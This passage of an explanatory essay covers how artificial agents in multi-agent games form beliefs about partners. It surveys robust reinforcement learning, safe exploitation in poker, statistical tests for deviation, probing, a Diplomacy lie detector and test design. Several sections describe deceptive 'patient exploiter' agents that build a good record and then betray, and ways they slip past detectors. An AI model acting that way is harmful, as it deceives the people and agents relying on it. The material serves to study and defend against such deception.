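Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, trained agents to form and use such beliefs. At the start of each game, an adversary trying to make the team fail may take control of one member's actions, and the other members do not know whom it controls. The game is Bayesian, meaning that players have hidden types and act on their beliefs about each other's types.

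Earlier methods looked for a single policy that did well on average over all the possible types. Li and colleagues instead let the policy depend on what the agent has seen so far:

maximise E[lowest V_θ that an adversary can cause], with each θ weighted by p(θ | history)

θ specifies which agents are corrupted, and V_θ is the team's expected reward in that case. Agents cannot apply Bayes' rule directly because they do not know how their teammates choose actions, so a neural network learns to estimate θ from the history, using training games where θ is known.

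In one test, four units fought three in the video game StarCraft II, and an adversary controlled one of the four. Agents that did not update their beliefs about their teammates sometimes saw the adversary's unit advance, mistook it for a teammate coming to help, and retreated, which left a badly damaged teammate alone under fire. Agents that updated their beliefs pulled back damaged units and concentrated their fire, and they did about as well as agents that knew who the adversary was. When there was no adversary, they cooperated about as well as agents trained only to cooperate.

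The adversary in these games is a saboteur whose only aim is to make the team fail. The researchers also assumed that at most one agent is corrupted and that it stays corrupted for the whole game. They proved that, given enough time, acting on the updated belief is at least as good as acting on the original one, because the belief approaches the truth. But an agent learns nothing from an adversary that behaves exactly like a teammate. An adversary that waits during a short battle loses its chance to do damage, but in trade it may gain by waiting for a larger order.

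### An exploiter that waits

An exploiter can learn which acts reassure a buyer and perform them. If the buyer sees three such acts and believes an honest supplier is four times as likely as an exploiter to perform each one, its odds that the supplier is honest rise from 9:1 to 576:1. The buyer then places an order fifty times the usual size, and the exploiter keeps the money.

The buyer went wrong by assuming that exploiters rarely behave well. If patient exploiters offer inspections as often as honest suppliers, an offer is no evidence of honesty and the probability should stay at 0.9. But that is above 5/6, so the buyer would rely on the supplier for the large order anyway. And 0.9 may be too high for large orders, since these attract exploiters.

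The buyer can protect itself from errors in its beliefs by limiting how much it risks at once. For example, it might be able to rely on the supplier for a tenth of the large order and guard the rest.

| | Honest supplier | Exploiter | Average at 0.9 | Average at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rely for the whole order** | 500 | −1,000 | 350 | 50 |
| **Rely for a tenth** | 320 | −100 | 278 | 194 |
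| **Guard the whole order** | 300 | 0 | 270 | 210 |

This limit lowers the average from 350 to 278, so a buyer that was certain of the 0.9 would not want it. The limit protects the buyer in case the true figure is lower. It would also have reduced the damage from the Learned Deviator in Diplomacy, which kept its contracts for about eighty turns before breaking one.

In a single round, no agent can act on a belief without some risk. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the player who wants a match believes the other will show heads. If it shows heads with probability (1 + λ)/2, it earns λ on average when the belief is right and −λ when it is wrong. A player that knew the other's choice would always earn 1, so this player earns 1 − λ less than that when its belief is right and 1 + λ less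 when it is wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves that no strategy can improve on this trade-off.

### Risking only earlier winnings

Over many rounds, an agent can limit its risks to what its opponent has already given away through mistakes. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe a method for doing this that the computer scientists Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2015, after first conjecturing that it was impossible. The method applies to two-player zero-sum games such as poker. In these games, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an agent its security value, *v*, but earns less from a weak player than a strategy that targets that player's mistakes. However, an agent that targets those mistakes can become exploitable itself.

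The method keeps a running balance, *k*, of what the opponent has given away, and starts it at zero. In each round the agent works out the best response to its current estimate of the opponent and how far below *v* that response could fall against the worst possible opponent. If this potential loss is no more than *k*, the agent plays the response. Otherwise it plays the equilibrium strategy. It then updates the balance:

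new *k* = old *k* + (expected payoff against the worst opponent that fits what it just saw) − *v*

Lucky wins do not raise the balance, because the formula counts only what the opponent's actions gave away. An opponent that pretends to be weak to set a trap must therefore first give away as much as the trap can win. Ganzfried and Sandholm's method requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which is too hard to compute for large games. Jeary and Turrini adapted it to approximate strategies by replacing *v* with the payoff that the agent's starting strategy guarantees.

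The buyer could keep a similar account for each supplier. The buyer's security value is 0, which is what it earns by guarding against an exploiter. Guarding against a supplier that delivers earns 6, so after four such orders the balance is 24 and the buyer can risk 20 on the fifth. If the supplier cheats on that order, the buyer still has 4. If the supplier is honest, the early caution has lost the buyer 16, and each further order adds 10 to the balance. After the first four orders, the buyer would need 98 more ordinary orders before it could risk 1,000 on a large one. An exploiter that returned under a new name would start again with a balance of zero.

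The guarantee is modest. A buyer that ends with 4 has more than its security value, but it would have had 24 if it had kept guarding.

### A limit tested against a decoy

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, limit an agent's risk even when it misjudges its opponent. Their agent plays Leduc hold'em, a small version of poker, starting with an equilibrium strategy. It counts the opponent's actions in 12 kinds of situation and treats a habit as a weakness only when the evidence places it clearly outside normal play. It then computes a response that assumes the opponent follows this habit only part of the time. Before using the response, the agent calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards it if that amount exceeds 0.15 chips a hand. An agent that has misjudged its opponent may gain less, but its expected loss stays within this limit.

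In one test, an opponent showed a major weakness until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to the most damaging reply. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for the same agent without a budget.

This safety limited what the agent gained from weak players. Against 24 flawed opponents, it won 0.209 chips a hand by the end of the games, whereas an agent that knew each opponent's exact strategy would have won 1.169. Much of the difference came from the time needed to confirm small flaws. It takes about 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent does something 28% of the time instead of 10%, and 800 hands gave only tens of observations of each kind of situation. Of 12 opponents with many slight flaws, the agent learned to exploit one within 800 hands and seven within 5,000. An agent trying to detect a partner that cheats slightly but often would also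 need many observations.

Both poker methods rely on knowing the worst an opponent could do, which is hard to calculate for a negotiation in ordinary language. Poker also has no cooperative partners whom an agent could lose by being too cautious. Damer and Gini propose a related method in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, for games where the players' interests may only partly conflict. Their agent combines its confidence in a prediction with a safety margin that sets how much risk it will accept.

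### False alarms in long relationships

Even a perfect record of a partner's actions can leave doubt about whether it is cheating, because the agreement itself may involve chance. Suppose two agents share a machine, and each agrees to give way at random half the time. If one gives way only four times out of ten, it may be cheating, but an honest agent would give way four times or fewer in more than a third of runs of ten.

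*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that cooperate until a statistical test finds enough evidence of a deviation, then punish forever. The paper compares this to how anti-doping agencies check whether changes in an athlete's biological measurements fit natural variation. The test can raise a false alarm, which ends a good relationship, or miss a deviation, which lets an exploiter continue.

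The researchers designed two tests. A running test re-examines the whole record as the game goes on and keeps the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long the game lasts. But it has been proven to deter only counterparts that deviate at a steady rate. A patient exploiter could build up a long good record that hides a late change in its behavior. A block test judges each stretch of rounds separately and deters any pattern of deviation, but it doesn't limit the overall probability of a false alarm. If each block had a 1% chance of a false alarm, two honest agents would have a 63% chance of entering permanent punishment within 100 blocks. Forgiveness would reduce the harm from each false alarm, as it does after accidents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

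### Probing before committing

An agent can also test a counterpart before trusting it. Suppose 70% of suppliers are honest, so the buyer would normally guard and earn 4.2 an order. It could first place a trial order a tenth of the usual size and rely on the supplier to deliver. The trial earns 1 from an honest supplier and loses 2 to an exploiter, for an average of 0.1. If every exploiter cheats on the trial, the buyer then knows whom to trust and averages 7 on each later order. However, a patient exploiter would deliver the trial order and wait to cheat on a larger one.

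The agents in *ConventionPlay* (October 2026) trained with some partners that followed a single convention and others that could adapt to several, but not all. Because an agent could not tell at first which kind of partner it had, it learned to probe by trying the most valuable convention before accepting its partner's. This probing explains why *ConventionPlay* agents did better than others with adaptive partners and slightly worse with fixed ones.

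In a 20-round matching game, the agents held out for three to six rounds against a partner that always made the least valuable choice, while most of the comparison agents gave in within one to three. This lowered their scores with fixed partners, usually by at most 5% but sometimes by more. In one version of a manufacturing game, the better of two *ConventionPlay* variants scored 74.3 with fixed partners, and the best alternative scored 81.3. Probing helped most in another version of that game, where each player tended to wait for the other to commit. There, with adaptive partners, the better variant scored 53.7 and the best alternative scored 14.5.

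All players in these games received the same reward, so nobody could profit from pretending to adapt. An exploiter could respond well to every low-stakes probe and misbehave only when the stakes were high. A conditional cooperator might also mistake several rounds of mismatched actions from probing for defection, and retaliate.

### Judging a proposal before acting on it

Diplomacy players often tell each other what they intend to do, which gives an agent a chance to spot a trap before the move. In *Should I Trust You?*, Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a detector for offers that are too good to be true. A program translates a message into the orders the sender promises to give and the orders the sender wants from the recipient. The detector then uses Cicero's estimates of each player's prospects to compare what would happen if either side acted differently.

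Let *r* be the recipient's own plan and *r̂* the orders that the sender requests. Let *s* be the sender's likely alternative plan and *ŝ* the orders it promises. With *u* for a player's expected future reward, the detector calculates three numbers:

bait = u_recipient(r̂, ŝ) − u_recipient(r, ŝ)

switch = u_recipient(r̂, ŝ) − u_recipient(r̂, s)

edge = u_sender(r̂, s) − u_sender(r, s)

The bait is what the recipient gains by agreeing if the sender keeps its promise. The switch is what the recipient loses, after agreeing, if the sender breaks that promise. The edge is what the sender gains when the recipient agrees and the sender follows its other plan. Suppose the recipient has a 10% chance of winning if it sticks to its own plan while the sender does as promised. If it agrees, its chance is 16% when the sender keeps the promise and 4% when it doesn't. The bait is 6 points and the switch is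 12. If the recipient's agreement raises a treacherous sender's chance from 13% to 20%, the edge is 7 points.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message. The researchers tested it on 1,000 messages between human players, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. The network flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies. The researchers also gave each message to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, along with the board and the orders Cicero expected the sender to give. Llama flagged 455 messages, of which 412 were true.

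Suppose, as in the buyer's example, that a player loses 20 by believing a lie and 4 by suspecting a true message.

| | Lies caught | True messages flagged | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Believe everything** | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |
| **Counterfactual detector** | 19 | 1 | 1,224 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | About 43 | 412 | About 2,390 |
| **Suspect everything** | 80 | 920 | 3,680 |

With these weights on the two kinds of error, a player would do better to believe every message than to follow Llama. Llama would beat the counterfactual detector only if believing a lie were at least 17 times as harmful as suspecting a true message.

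Llama often flagged a sender's promise as deceptive merely because it differed from Cicero's prediction. Since a player usually has several reasonable moves, this meant flagging plans that were unexpected but honest. The counterfactual detector's single false alarm was more understandable. Germany could have profited from breaking an offer it had made to Russia, but it kept its word. The detector can identify an opportunity for betrayal, but it can't predict whether the sender will take it.

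The detector missed 61 of the 80 lies. In 41 of these cases, the program found no concrete proposal to analyse, and the lies were of other kinds, such as false excuses or professions of loyalty. Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to catch as many lies as possible, so this result falls well short of their goal. On a second collection of games, which included Cicero, people checked the flagged messages against the senders' later orders and found that 73% were deceptive, but this check could not measure how many lies the detector missed. The comparison is also weak evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than Llama 3.1 8B.

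### What a fair test needs

An agent that trusts everyone and one that trusts nobody can have the same average score. If exactly 5/6 of suppliers are honest, both average 5 per order, but the trusting buyer loses to exploiters while the guarded one earns less from honest suppliers. A fair test therefore has to report these separately:

exploitation loss = payoff from guarding against the exploiter − the agent's payoff

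false-alarm loss = payoff from mutual cooperation with a good partner − the agent's payoff

The second formula uses mutual cooperation as its standard because the best response to a partner that never retaliates may be to exploit it. An agent should not get a worse score for declining to exploit such a partner.

The test should include at least four kinds of counterpart, without telling the agent which one it has met.

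| Counterpart | Behaviour | Mistake it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative stranger** | Follows a different convention and gains nothing from a mismatch | Treating unfamiliar habits as bad faith |
| **Conditional cooperator** | Cooperates until the agent appears to defect | Starting a feud through a false alarm or a careless probe |
| **Patient exploiter** | Behaves well until a breach pays most | Risking too much because of a good record |
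| **Honest blunderer** | Tries to cooperate but makes costly errors | Punishing accidents as if they were deliberate |

*ConventionPlay* included only partners who shared the agent's reward, and Li and Huang's poker games included only opponents. Savcı's shared-resource game included both cooperative teammates and free-riders that learned to wait, but those free-riders sometimes took less than a simpler one that always claimed the resource. A test should therefore use both simple handwritten exploiters and ones trained against the finished agent.

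The share of a detector's alarms that are correct depends on how common exploiters are, so it is not enough to judge the detector. In the Diplomacy test, 8% of messages were lies and 95% of the counterfactual detector's alarms were correct. If only 1% of messages were lies and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 69% of its alarms would be correct. Researchers should also report how often a detector flags honest counterparts and how often it misses exploiters.

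The stakes also have to vary, and the games have to last long enough for an exploiter to gain by waiting. In a test that ended after ten small orders, a patient exploiter might never cheat, and its record would then look the same as an honest supplier's.
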